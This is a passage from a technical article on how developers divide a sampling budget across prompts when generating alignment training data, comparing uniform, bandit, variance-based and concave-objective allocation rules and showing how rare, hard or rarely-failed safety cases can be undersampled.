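# Allocating compute across prompts when generating alignment training data

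## How samples become training data, and why the split between prompts matters

Much of the text that developers use to align language models comes from language models. A developer collects prompts, has a model write several responses to each, and passes the responses to a judge, which may be a person, a second model or a program that checks answers. The developer then uses the judge's verdicts to turn the responses into training data. Generating responses takes compute, so the developer sets a sampling budget, the total number of responses (or tokens) that the model may generate, and has to divide it among the prompts.

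With 10,000 prompts and a budget of 80,000 responses, the obvious split is eight each, which is called uniform allocation. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats every prompt as equally informative, although the model may answer one prompt perfectly every time and have almost no chance at another. Under adaptive allocation, the number of samples a prompt gets depends on its earlier results or on a prediction about it. The developer might draw two pilot samples for every prompt, look at the verdicts, and allocate the remaining 60,000 where they seem likely to help most. Methods differ in how they define what helps most, and so they differ in which prompts get fewer samples.

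Researchers have developed most of these methods on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The arithmetic below also applies when a judge checks for harm, but the experimental results may not carry over.

### Three uses for a sample

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to turn samples into training data. The developer keeps the responses that the judge accepts, discards the rest, and fine-tunes a model on what remains. In *Marathoner* (2026), a typical recent case, a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 computer tasks through each of three agent programs, with unit tests as the judge. Between 13,078 and 14,159 attempts per program succeeded, so at most 27% of the tasks can have contributed an example through any one program. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call this procedure standard for training agents, and note that it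 discards a large portion of the attempts on hard tasks, even though some are partly correct. Where the judge gives scores, the filter can leave a prompt with no examples even if every prompt was sampled equally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through five prompts with four scored responses each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives one example per prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6.

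Preference training needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a verdict on which response is better. The developer either fits a reward model to the verdicts and trains against its scores, or trains on the pairs directly. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the judge prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$, where $r$ is an unobserved quality score. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which 30 models answer every prompt, a set of small networks predicts each response's score along with an uncertainty, and two of the 30 responses go to the judge. The verdicts then update the predictions for the next batch. With good pair selection, the pipeline matched or beat fixed recipes on as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. In any such scheme, if every candidate response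 is harmless, the pair can teach the model about style or accuracy but contains no example of the harm to avoid.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and the judge assigns each a reward. The update makes higher-reward rollouts more likely and lower-reward ones less likely, and the changed model then generates new rollouts. Because the model's strengths shift between steps, the developer must decide again at each step how to allocate compute across prompts.

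### Four decisions that are easy to run together

A developer decides which prompts enter the pool or the current batch, how many responses each prompt gets, which responses go to the judge, and how much weight each judged response gets in training. Any of these decisions can be adaptive while the others stay fixed.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, choose prompts adaptively but draw the same number of rollouts for each. Nguyen and colleagues take the batch as given and divide the rollouts within it. Melikidze and colleagues generate 30 responses for every prompt and reduce only the number of judgments, so claims about their method do not apply to the number of samples per prompt. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, separate how many rollouts a prompt receives from how much it influences the update.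 One version of their method draws up to 32 rollouts for a difficult prompt, keeps only four per prompt for the update, and restores some of the difficult prompt's influence by multiplying its gradient (the direction and size of the change to the model), so a prompt with eight times as many rollouts as another need not have eight times the influence.

The decisions also interact over time. *CERO* (2026) describes a scheduler that gives every admitted prompt a group of the same size, but controls which prompts it admits, how often they return and how much compute it uses per round. A prompt admitted ten times with eight rollouts each time gets 80 samples, while one admitted once gets eight. The scheduler therefore allocates samples adaptively over the whole run, even though the group size is fixed. In supervised training, prompts can contribute unequally even without an adaptive rule. If the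 developer keeps every accepted response, eight samples yield about seven training examples from a prompt the model gets right 90% of the time, and on average less than one from a prompt it gets right 10% of the time.

### Pass rate and the mixed group

Those percentages are pass rates. The pass rate $p$ of a prompt is the probability that the judge accepts one sampled response to it. It depends on both the current model and the current judge. With a lenient judge, the pass rate can be near 1 even on a prompt that the model answers badly.

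A developer can only estimate $p$ from samples, and a small sample can mislead. Eight failures in a row may suggest that a prompt is hopeless, but at $p = 0.1$ this happens $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time. (Xiong and colleagues print 19% for this case, which is the value for sixteen rollouts.) They found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, solved 26.5% of problems on a single try but solved 81.3% at least once in 256 tries. A small sample can also make a prompt look easier than it is. Xiong and colleagues also sampled from a checkpoint of the same model after 400 steps of reinforcement learning, when it solved far more problems on a single try. With four samples per prompt, all of the checkpoint's answers were correct on 35.3% of prompts. With 256 samples, that fell to 10.2%, so most of the prompts that looked perfect at four samples had failures that the smaller sample missed.

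Reinforcement learning makes this a direct problem, because a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), learns only from differences within a group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A rollout's advantage sets the direction and strength of its effect on the model. Suppose eight rollouts are scored 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. If exactly one is acceptable, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If exactly one is unacceptable, the failure has an advantage of about −2.65 and each success about 0.38. If all eight rewards are equal, the numerator of every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards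 for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds nothing to the gradient, even if all its rollouts were wrong.

So GRPO needs a mixed group, one with both acceptable and unacceptable rollouts; a uniform-reward group gives it no signal. If rollouts are independent, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

since the two subtracted terms are the chances of all passes and all failures. For $G = 8$ this is about 99% at $p = 0.5$. It falls to 15% at $p = 0.02$ and to 0.8% at $p = 0.999$.

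*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the average number of rollouts needed to get a mixed group, which is $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$. That is 3 at $p = 0.5$, about 100 at $p = 0.01$ and about 1,000 at $p = 0.999$. At $p = 0.01$, a 90% chance of a mixed group takes 229 rollouts. Li, Chen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight rollouts for each of 256 prompts per step, and found that more than 40% of the rollouts contributed nothing to the updates. This waste is the main reason for adaptive allocation in reinforcement learning.

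### Bandit methods

Many allocation rules come from bandit theory. The name refers to a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. In the basic model in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has a fixed set of options, called arms, and a number of rounds. In each round it pulls one arm and observes a random reward from that arm's unknown distribution, but not what the other arms would have given. Always pulling the arm with the best record so far (exploitation) may overlook a better arm, while trying the others (exploration) gives up reward. Regret, or more exactly cumulative regret, is the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm pulled.

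Two families of rules keep this regret low. Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus to each arm's observed average, typically $\sqrt{2\ln t / n}$ for an arm with $n$ pulls after $t$ rounds, and pull the arm with the highest total. An arm with few pulls has a large bonus, so it gets tried again. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one random value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) traces Thompson's rule to 1933 and confidence bounds to 1985, and reports that Thompson sampling often does better in practice, although its guarantees were proved much later and are generally slightly weaker.

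Low cumulative regret is the wrong goal when only the final choice matters. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast a trial on severely ill patients, where every wrong treatment harms someone, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where only the product that finally goes on sale matters. The second problem is pure exploration, which is measured by simple regret, the gap between the best arm and the arm the algorithm recommends at the end. They proved that the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger the simple regret it must risk. Keeping cumulative regret low allows only a logarithmic number of pulls for inferior arms, whereas simple regret falls fastest in the long run when every arm's pulls grow in proportion to the total. Uniform allocation is therefore a reasonable benchmark for pure exploration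 when the budget is large, though rules designed for low cumulative regret can still beat it when the budget is small or moderate. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) also concludes that pure exploration calls for different algorithms.

Generating data is more like testing a cream than treating hospital patients. A bad response uses as much compute as a good one and, inside a training run, normally hurts nobody. But even pure exploration is an awkward fit, because in this form it ends by recommending one arm, and a developer has little use for the single best prompt when the aim is to get usable data from thousands of them. A proof that a bandit method has low regret, of either kind, does not by itself show that the method serves this aim.

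Anyone using a bandit method must also decide what counts as an arm and how to define its reward. Qu and colleagues treat each prompt as an arm and use Thompson sampling from a running distribution over its pass rate to guide the choice of the next batch. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats each category of problem as an arm. The arm's reward is the average size of the advantages in the category, which is highest at a pass rate of 0.5, and is updated with a moving average because rewards drift as the model learns. Melikidze and colleagues treat the prompt as given and the candidate responses as arms, chosen two at a time for comparison. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) also treats each possible response as an arm, in the special case of training on one prompt.

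The choice of the bandit's reward matters more than the choice between confidence bounds and Thompson sampling. If prompts are the arms and the reward is an accepted response, a low-regret algorithm puts most of the budget into prompts the model already handles. If the reward is learning signal, the budget shifts towards prompts with middling pass rates. Neither reward accounts for harm unless the developer adds a measure of it.

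### Coverage, and three ways to miss a dangerous case

Prompt coverage is the share of prompts that get any samples, and success coverage is the share that get at least one acceptable response. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts, so prompt coverage was complete, but the filter kept responses for only 1,940 of them, a success coverage of 32%. (The paper calls this 32% "prompt coverage".) Prompts without an acceptable response can still be used in training. In *Aryabhata* (2025), four samples per question left 31,470 questions without a correct answer, and the developers kept those questions for reinforcement learning.

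Category coverage describes how samples and usable data are distributed across different kinds of situations. Success coverage can reach 99% even if the missing 1% includes every prompt about overdoses.

The same care is necessary with the word "edge case", which covers at least three different things:

- A hard prompt has a low pass rate. Suppose a user hides a request for nerve-agent instructions inside a word puzzle, and the model solves the puzzle and complies 98 times in 100.
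- A rare prompt is of a kind that makes up a small share of the pool, whatever its pass rate. Suppose five prompts in 100,000 are messages in Wolof from someone who has taken too many painkillers, and the model responds acceptably 60% of the time.
- A rare failure is an unacceptable response to a prompt whose pass rate is close to 1. Suppose the model answers a common question about cleaning a bathroom correctly 999 times in 1,000, and once recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

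Each of these prompts is a safety-relevant edge case, meaning a situation that is rare, hard or rarely failed, and where a bad response would do harm. Drawing eight samples per prompt works very differently for each of them.

| Example | Pass rate | At least one acceptable response | At least one failure | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised weapons request (hard) | 0.02 | 15% | almost 100% | 15% |
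| Overdose message in Wolof (rare) | 0.6 | 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| Bathroom cleaning (rarely failed) | 0.999 | almost 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

More samples help with the disguised request because they raise the chance of finding a refusal to train on. They also help with the cleaning question, but there the developer is looking for a failure, and rejection sampling discards failures. If sampling stops after the first few acceptable answers, the developer will almost never find this failure, though users would see it a thousand times a day if they asked a million such questions daily.

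Eight samples per prompt are plenty for the Wolof messages, but there are only five prompts, so drawing a hundred more responses to each would still teach the model about only five wordings. More prompts would help, as would an allocation floor (a guaranteed minimum number of samples for the category) if the allocation rule tends to give it too few. The three conditions can also occur together. If the model's pass rate on those five messages were 0.02 instead of 0.6, uniform allocation would draw 40 samples in total, with a 45% chance that none were acceptable.

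## Theory: how many samples each rule gives a prompt

The rules are compared here on a sampling budget of 80 responses and five prompts with pass rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.999. The prompt at 0.02 could be the disguised weapons request from the previous section, and the prompt at 0.999 could be the question about cleaning a bathroom. Uniform allocation gives each prompt 16 samples. For now, the comparison assumes that the developer knows the pass rates exactly. No real developer does, but the assumption separates what each rule is designed to do from the effects of estimation errors.

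### Low regret

Suppose each prompt is an arm and each accepted response pays 1. The cleaning question is then the best arm. If we ignore noise in the averages, the upper confidence bound method samples a prompt whose pass rate lies $\Delta$ below the best one only while its bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ (for $n$ of the $t$ samples so far) is at least $\Delta$, which means

$$n \le \frac{2\ln t}{\Delta^2}.$$

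Noise makes the constant larger, but the number of samples a prompt gets still grows logarithmically with the total. For the weapons request, $\Delta$ is 0.979, so it would get fewer than 30 of a million samples.

With only 80 samples, the bonuses still matter a lot. The split that gives all five prompts the same total of average and bonus is about 8, 5, 4, 30 and 33. The cleaning question gets the most samples because it reliably yields accepted responses. There is a 3.2% chance that at least one of its 33 samples fails, which would lower its average and reduce the number of samples it gets.

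### Low variance

A developer may care more about the accuracy of an estimate, either of the pass rates or of the gradient. If one sample of prompt $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the average of $n_i$ independent samples has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, minimise the total of these variances for a fixed budget $B$. They add a multiplier $\mu$ for the budget and set the derivative of

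$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \mu\Big(\sum_i n_i - B\Big)$$

with respect to each $n_i$ to zero. This gives $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2 = \mu$, so $n_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$, and the budget fixes the scale:

$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

A pass-or-fail verdict has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.03 at $p = 0.999$. The five prompts get about 33, 26, 9, 9 and 2 samples, and the total variance is 35% lower than under uniform allocation.

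Going from verdicts to gradients takes further assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues spell them out for Dr. GRPO and RLOO, two relatives of GRPO that subtract an average reward from each rollout's reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. They assume that rollouts are independent and that the length of the gradient vector from a rollout is uncorrelated with its reward. They also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and they analyse the lengths of gradients instead of the full vectors. Under these assumptions, the variance of a prompt's contribution is

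$$\frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}\ \text{ for RLOO} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)(n-1)}{n^2}\ \text{ for Dr. GRPO},$$

where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the gradient lengths. When they compute an allocation, they take $\sigma_Z$ to be the same for every prompt. For RLOO, $n-1$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, within a lower and an upper bound on $n$.

The lower bound on rollouts per prompt, which must be at least 3, matters because the Dr. GRPO variance is zero at $n = 1$. A single rollout's reward equals its own average, so its advantage is zero. Without a lower bound, a method that only minimised variance could draw one rollout for a prompt and learn nothing from it. With a lower bound of 3, the RLOO version of the rule gives the five prompts about 32, 26, 10, 10 and 3 rollouts.

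Fang and colleagues derive a rule in terms of $\sigma$ but in practice allocate samples in proportion to $p(1-p)$, the square of the verdict's standard deviation. They argue that prompts with middling pass rates also tend to produce more varied responses, which raises $\sigma$ further. If the verdicts alone determine $\sigma$, though, allocating in proportion to $\sigma_i^2$ has no benefit over uniform allocation, because both give a total variance of $N\sum_i\sigma_i^2/B$ across $N$ prompts. In the example, the split would be about 44, 28, 3, 3 and 0 before applying the minimum and maximum that Fang and colleagues impose.

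The same proportions can also determine how often each prompt is chosen. In one experiment, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) draws each batch of 16 prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to a running estimate of $\sigma$. The cleaning question would enter a batch about one-sixteenth as often as the prompt at 0.5.

GRPO itself divides by the group's standard deviation, and this changes the argument. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, consider a group of $G$ rollouts of which $k$ are acceptable. They prove that the GRPO update for the prompt is

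$$g = s\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradient directions of the acceptable and unacceptable rollouts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the factor would be $s^2$. In a large group, the division also gives the advantages the same spread at every pass rate, so the case for sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ disappears. If gradient lengths are similar, minimising the total noise would call for groups of roughly equal size.

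Other measures of noise favour prompts at the extremes. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in the normalised gradient that, other things being equal, rises as the variance of a prompt's rewards falls. Bay and Yearick work out how large a group must be before the average update comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its large-group value, and get approximately

$$G \ge \frac{1}{8\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}.$$

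A prompt at 0.5 needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of the large-group update, and a prompt at 0.05 needs 69. Bay and Yearick offer these as group sizes for individual prompts and don't assume a fixed budget. A developer who split 80 samples in these proportions would give 72 to the cleaning question.

The two approaches conflict because they measure error differently. The variance rule minimises absolute error, and a prompt whose verdict rarely changes adds little to it. Bay and Yearick measure error relative to the prompt's own signal, and for the cleaning question that signal depends entirely on an event that happens once in 1,000 samples.

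### A concave objective

The standard objective in reinforcement learning is the average pass rate, so raising one prompt from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as raising another from 0.5 to 0.52. Xiong and colleagues replace it with the average of $f(p)$ for a concave function $f$, which makes improvements on hard prompts count for more. By the chain rule, the gradient for a prompt becomes $f'(p)\,\nabla p$. With $f(p) = \log p$, the weight is $1/p$, which is 50 for the weapons request, 2 for the prompt at 0.5 and about 1 for the cleaning question. Going from 0.02 to 0.04 is then worth as much as going from 0.5 to 1. Choosing $f(p) = \sqrt{p}$ favors hard prompts less strongly, with a weight of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$.

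The developer can apply the weight to the gradient or to the number of samples. Under uniform allocation, weighting the gradient usually does nothing for the weapons request, because 72% of the time none of its 16 samples is acceptable and the gradient to be multiplied by 50 is zero. Sampling in proportion to $1/p$ gives the five prompts about 3, 7, 68, 1 and 1 samples, and summing over the rollouts gives prompts with more samples more influence. With 68 samples, the weapons request's chance of at least one acceptable response rises from 28% to 75%.

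This leaves 12 samples for the other four prompts. Xiong and colleagues consider such a split too aggressive and mostly compromise by sampling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$ and multiplying the gradient by the remaining factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$. The five prompts then get about 9, 14, 44, 6 and 6 samples.

The square root also comes out of a variance calculation. Suppose the developer puts the whole weight $1/p$ on the gradient and averages over each prompt's rollouts. The number of rollouts then affects only the noise. Each prompt contributes variance $\sigma^2/(np^2)$, and the same steps as before give $n$ proportional to $\sigma/p$. If the algorithm does not subtract an average reward, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $p$ and $n$ to $1/\sqrt{p}$. If it does, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and

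$$n \propto \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which gives about 8, 16, 55, 1 and 0. Xiong and colleagues point out that with the standard objective, where the weight is 1, the same calculation sends most samples to prompts near 0.5. Two developers who both minimise variance can therefore disagree completely about a hard prompt if they train towards different objectives.

A stopping rule can produce the $1/p$ split without any estimate of $p$. If the developer samples each prompt until $K$ responses are acceptable, the average number of samples is $K/p$. In a second version, the developer continues until there are $K$ acceptable and $K$ unacceptable responses. With $K = 1$ and no limit, the five prompts would need about 3, 5, 50, 50 and 1,000 samples on average. Under this version the developer keeps sampling until even a rare failure appears, but a real run needs a cap. With the cap of 32 that Xiong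 and colleagues use, the chance of catching the cleaning question's failure is 3%.

### At least one acceptable response

For rejection sampling, a developer may simply want as many prompts as possible to end up with an acceptable response. After $n$ samples, a prompt has one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The next sample adds the chance that all $n$ earlier ones failed and this one passes:

$$p(1-p)^n.$$

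This gain shrinks with every sample of the same prompt, so the best plan is to give each new sample to the prompt where the gain is currently largest. The cleaning question gets one of the first samples, with a gain of 0.999. A second would add only 0.001, so later samples go to other prompts. The gain for the weapons request starts at 0.02 but falls slowly, and is still about 0.007 after 53 samples. The final split is 7, 16, 54, 2 and 1. On average, 4.63 of the five prompts get an acceptable response, against 4.25 under uniform allocation.

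*Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in reinforcement learning and proves that the step-by-step procedure is optimal. Because the pass rates are unknown, the method draws eight pilot samples for each prompt, initially treats every pass rate as equally likely, and updates on the results. After eight failures, the expected gains from the next three samples are 0.100, 0.082 and 0.068. After eight passes, they are 0.900, 0.082 and 0.014. The 0.900 is high only because the formula ignores acceptable responses from the pilot, so even a prompt with a perfect record gets a few more samples.

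During one training run, 15% of prompts had no correct answer in eight pilot samples, and these prompts received 58% of the remaining budget. They got an average of 104 extra rollouts each and ended with 3.6 correct ones. The 51% of prompts with eight correct answers received 12% of the remaining budget, or between five and six extra rollouts each. Wang and colleagues also tried giving the whole remainder to prompts with eight failures, which made the model worse on hard problems. It solved 56.7% of a set of competition problems at least once in 1,024 tries, compared with 70.0% under their own rule.

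### The prompt that fails once in 1,000

The table collects the splits, rounded to whole samples, so some rows do not add up to exactly 80.

| Rule | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.999 | Chance of seeing the 0.999 prompt fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Low regret, paid per accepted response | 8 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 33 | 3.2% |
| Low variance, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 33 | 26 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.2% |
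| Log objective, $1/p$ | 3 | 7 | 68 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Log objective, $1/\sqrt{p}$ | 9 | 14 | 44 | 6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| At least one acceptable response | 7 | 16 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 0.1% |

The weapons request gets between 4 and 68 samples, so whether adaptive allocation undersamples hard prompts depends on the rule. The cleaning question gets few samples under every adaptive rule except the low-regret one, which not many developers would choose for generating data.

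Uniform allocation would rarely catch the failure either, since 16 samples miss it 98.4% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the developer needs $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.999$, or about 3,000 samples of this one prompt, which is 37 times the whole budget. For a single prompt, cutting from 16 samples to 2 makes very little difference.

The number of failures found changes more across a large pool. Suppose a model fails on each of 10,000 different household questions once in 1,000 samples. The developer would see about 160 failures with 16 samples per question, about 20 with two, and about 10 with one. If what the model learns from one dangerous answer carries over to similar questions, the larger set of failures could be quite useful, even though the developer still wouldn't have seen the model fail on most of the questions.

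### Adding a weight for severity

The variance rule is easy to extend to account for how bad a failure would be. Let $w_i$ be the severity of a failure on prompt $i$, and suppose the developer wants an accurate estimate of the severity-weighted sum of the failure rates. Each prompt contributes variance $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/n_i$, so $n_i$ is proportional to $w_i\sigma_i$. If the cleaning question has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the split becomes about 9, 7, 3, 3 and 58. The chance of catching the failure rises from 0.2% to 5.6%, which is better than with uniform allocation but still poor.

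The developer has to decide whether the weight multiplies the failure rate or the variance. If it multiplies the variance, only its square root affects the allocation, and the cleaning question gets 17 samples, about the same as under uniform allocation.

Giving one severe prompt more samples can also leave fewer for another. In the split above, the weapons request drops from 9 samples to 3, although few people would call it less serious than a bad cleaning tip. If both have a weight of 100, the weapons request gets about 62 samples and the cleaning question 14, because under equal weights the variance rule gives more samples to the prompt whose verdict varies more.

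The methods in the papers above contain no weight of this kind. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest. It writes the total noise of a batch as a sum over bins of prompts and weights each bin by its frequency, meaning its share of the batch. Doubling a bin's share doubles its weight, but it also doubles the number of rollouts needed to give every prompt in the bin one more. The two effects cancel, so minimising the sum for a fixed total number of rollouts again gives each prompt samples in proportion to its standard deviation. A severity weight does change the allocation, because it doesn't affect how many rollouts a bin needs.

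### When pass rates drift

Every update to the model changes the pass rates, so old verdicts gradually become less useful. Wang and colleagues therefore draw new pilot samples at every step and keep no records, which takes a quarter of their budget (8 of 32 rollouts per prompt). Nguyen and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which each new result also updates the estimates for prompts with similar text, even if those prompts have not been sampled again.

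Xiong and colleagues and *CERO* keep a running count of passes and failures for each prompt and let old entries fade. *CERO* describes the pass rate by a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which are roughly the numbers of passes and failures seen so far, plus starting values $a_0$ and $b_0$. After a round with $S$ passes and $F$ failures,

$$a \leftarrow a_0 + \rho\,(a - a_0) + S, \qquad b \leftarrow b_0 + \rho\,(b - b_0) + F,$$

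where $\rho$ is at most 1. At $\rho = 1$ nothing fades. The expected value of $p(1-p)$ under this distribution is

$$\hat q = \frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)},$$

which serves as the estimate of how much a prompt's rewards will vary.

Forgetting limits how precise the estimate can become. With $\rho = 0.9$, starting values of 1, and eight rollouts of the cleaning question every round, the faded counts level off at 80. Even if no rollout ever fails, $\hat q$ settles at 0.012, twelve times the true value of 0.001, so a rule based on this estimate gives the question more samples than it would if it used the true value. If the scheduler then stops sampling the question, the counts keep fading, and after 20 rounds $\hat q$ has climbed to 0.072, which makes the scheduler more likely to return to it. Forgetting therefore acts as a weak allocation floor. But it also fades the failures the developer most wanted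 to find. A single observed failure roughly doubles $\hat q$ at first, but 20 rounds later only 12% of it remains in the count.

### One budget for the whole run

Most of the rules above divide a batch's budget and then start again with the next batch. *CERO* treats all of training as one allocation problem. There are $M$ prompts, $K$ rounds and a total budget $B$, so an equal share is $R = B/M$. If prompt $i$ receives $z_i$ samples over the whole run, the scheduler aims to maximise

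$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} U(q_i, z_i), \qquad U(q,z) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{4\lambda q z}{R}\right),$$

where $q_i$ stands for $p_i(1-p_i)$ and $\lambda$ sets how quickly returns diminish. The first samples of a prompt add the most utility, and each later one adds less.

The best plan depends heavily on $\lambda$. If the 80 samples are the budget for a whole run and the pass rates stay fixed, the five prompts get about 36, 44, 0, 0 and 0 samples at $\lambda = 1$. The prompt at 0.5 gets fewer than the prompt at 0.2 because further samples stop adding much utility sooner. At $\lambda = 3$ the split is about 15, 20, 22, 22 and 0. The weapons request goes from no samples to more than an equal share, while the cleaning question gets none until $\lambda$ reaches about 18.

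The scheduler cannot compute this plan in advance because future pass rates are unknown. Instead, it tracks the value of another sample for each prompt and a single threshold for the whole budget. In each round it admits the prompts whose value exceeds the threshold, starting with the highest, until it runs out of capacity. A prompt's value falls if it has received more samples than its estimated variance justifies and rises if it has received fewer. The threshold rises when compute use runs ahead of the average and falls when it lags behind.

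*CERO* proves a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best plan made with full knowledge of the $q_i$. For fixed pass rates, the shortfall per prompt is at most

$$\min\left\{1,\ \ \lambda\,\frac{N_{\max} + G_B/M}{\bar N}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt K} \;+\; 8\lambda\,\frac{N_{\max}}{\bar N}\,\bar e\right\}.$$

Here $N_{\max}$ is the most a prompt can receive in one round and $\bar N$ is the average it receives. $G_B$ measures how far the amount used in one round can deviate from the average, and $\bar e$ is the average error in the estimates of $q$. The first term comes from deciding round by round, and it shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The second remains as long as the estimates are wrong. Drifting pass rates add a third term, proportional to the sum over rounds of the largest change in any prompt's $q$. The bound holds for every run, not just on average.

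At realistic sizes the bound is too loose to be useful. *CERO*'s experiments had 500 rounds and about 8,500 problems, with eight responses for each admitted problem and an average of 0.06 responses per problem per round. With these numbers, the first term alone is about $6\lambda$. The slope of $U$ is never more than $\lambda/R$, so even the best plan has a value of at most $\lambda$ per prompt, and no scheduler could fall short of it by more than that. The first term would drop below $\lambda$ only after about 18,000 rounds with the same average number of responses per round. The scheduler beat uniform allocation in the experiments, but the theorem does not explain why.

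Even a tighter bound would apply only to $U$, a formula that stands in for how much the model learns from a prompt. *CERO* states that its guarantees apply to this surrogate and leaves the trained model's performance to experiments. The optimality proof by Wang and colleagues concerns the expected number of prompts with a further acceptable response, and the one by Nguyen and colleagues concerns noise in the gradient. None of these results takes harm into account, so every allocation in the table and every proof would stay the same if a geometry problem with a pass rate of 0.02 replaced the weapons request.

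The proofs also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. A pass rate of 0.02 on the weapons request could mean that the model refuses once in 50 tries, or that it never refuses and the judge mistakes one harmful answer in 50 for a refusal. In the second case, the last rule in the table would still produce a provably optimal allocation, but it would give this request 54 of the 80 samples, and the developer would train the model on any harmful answer that passed.

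## Theory: when rare and hard prompts are missed

The splits above assume that the developer knows every pass rate and can sample every prompt. In practice, developers often have more prompts than they can judge, and they have to estimate pass rates from a few samples. Either problem can keep a prompt out of the training data.

### Random sampling can miss an unusual prompt

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can fail badly in preference training. The budget is $T$ comparisons, and in each one a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer has $N$ prompts, many more than $T$, so it can't cover them all and draws prompts at random.

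The proof assumes a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot\theta^*$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. The features could be the numbers a language model computes just before its last layer. A comparison between two responses depends only on $z$, the first response's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-z\cdot\theta^*})$.

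In the example that Das and colleagues construct, every prompt has two possible responses, $a$ and $a'$, and $a$ is always better. The $N-1$ ordinary prompts all have the same feature difference, and one odd prompt has a different one:

$$z_{\text{ordinary}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad z_{\text{odd}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

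The true margin $z\cdot\theta^*$ is $\alpha/2$ in both cases, but comparisons on ordinary prompts provide information only about the first weight. If the developer draws only ordinary prompts and $a$ wins every time, the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. With these weights, the odd prompt has a margin of $-\alpha/2$, so the trained policy picks the worse response on that prompt.

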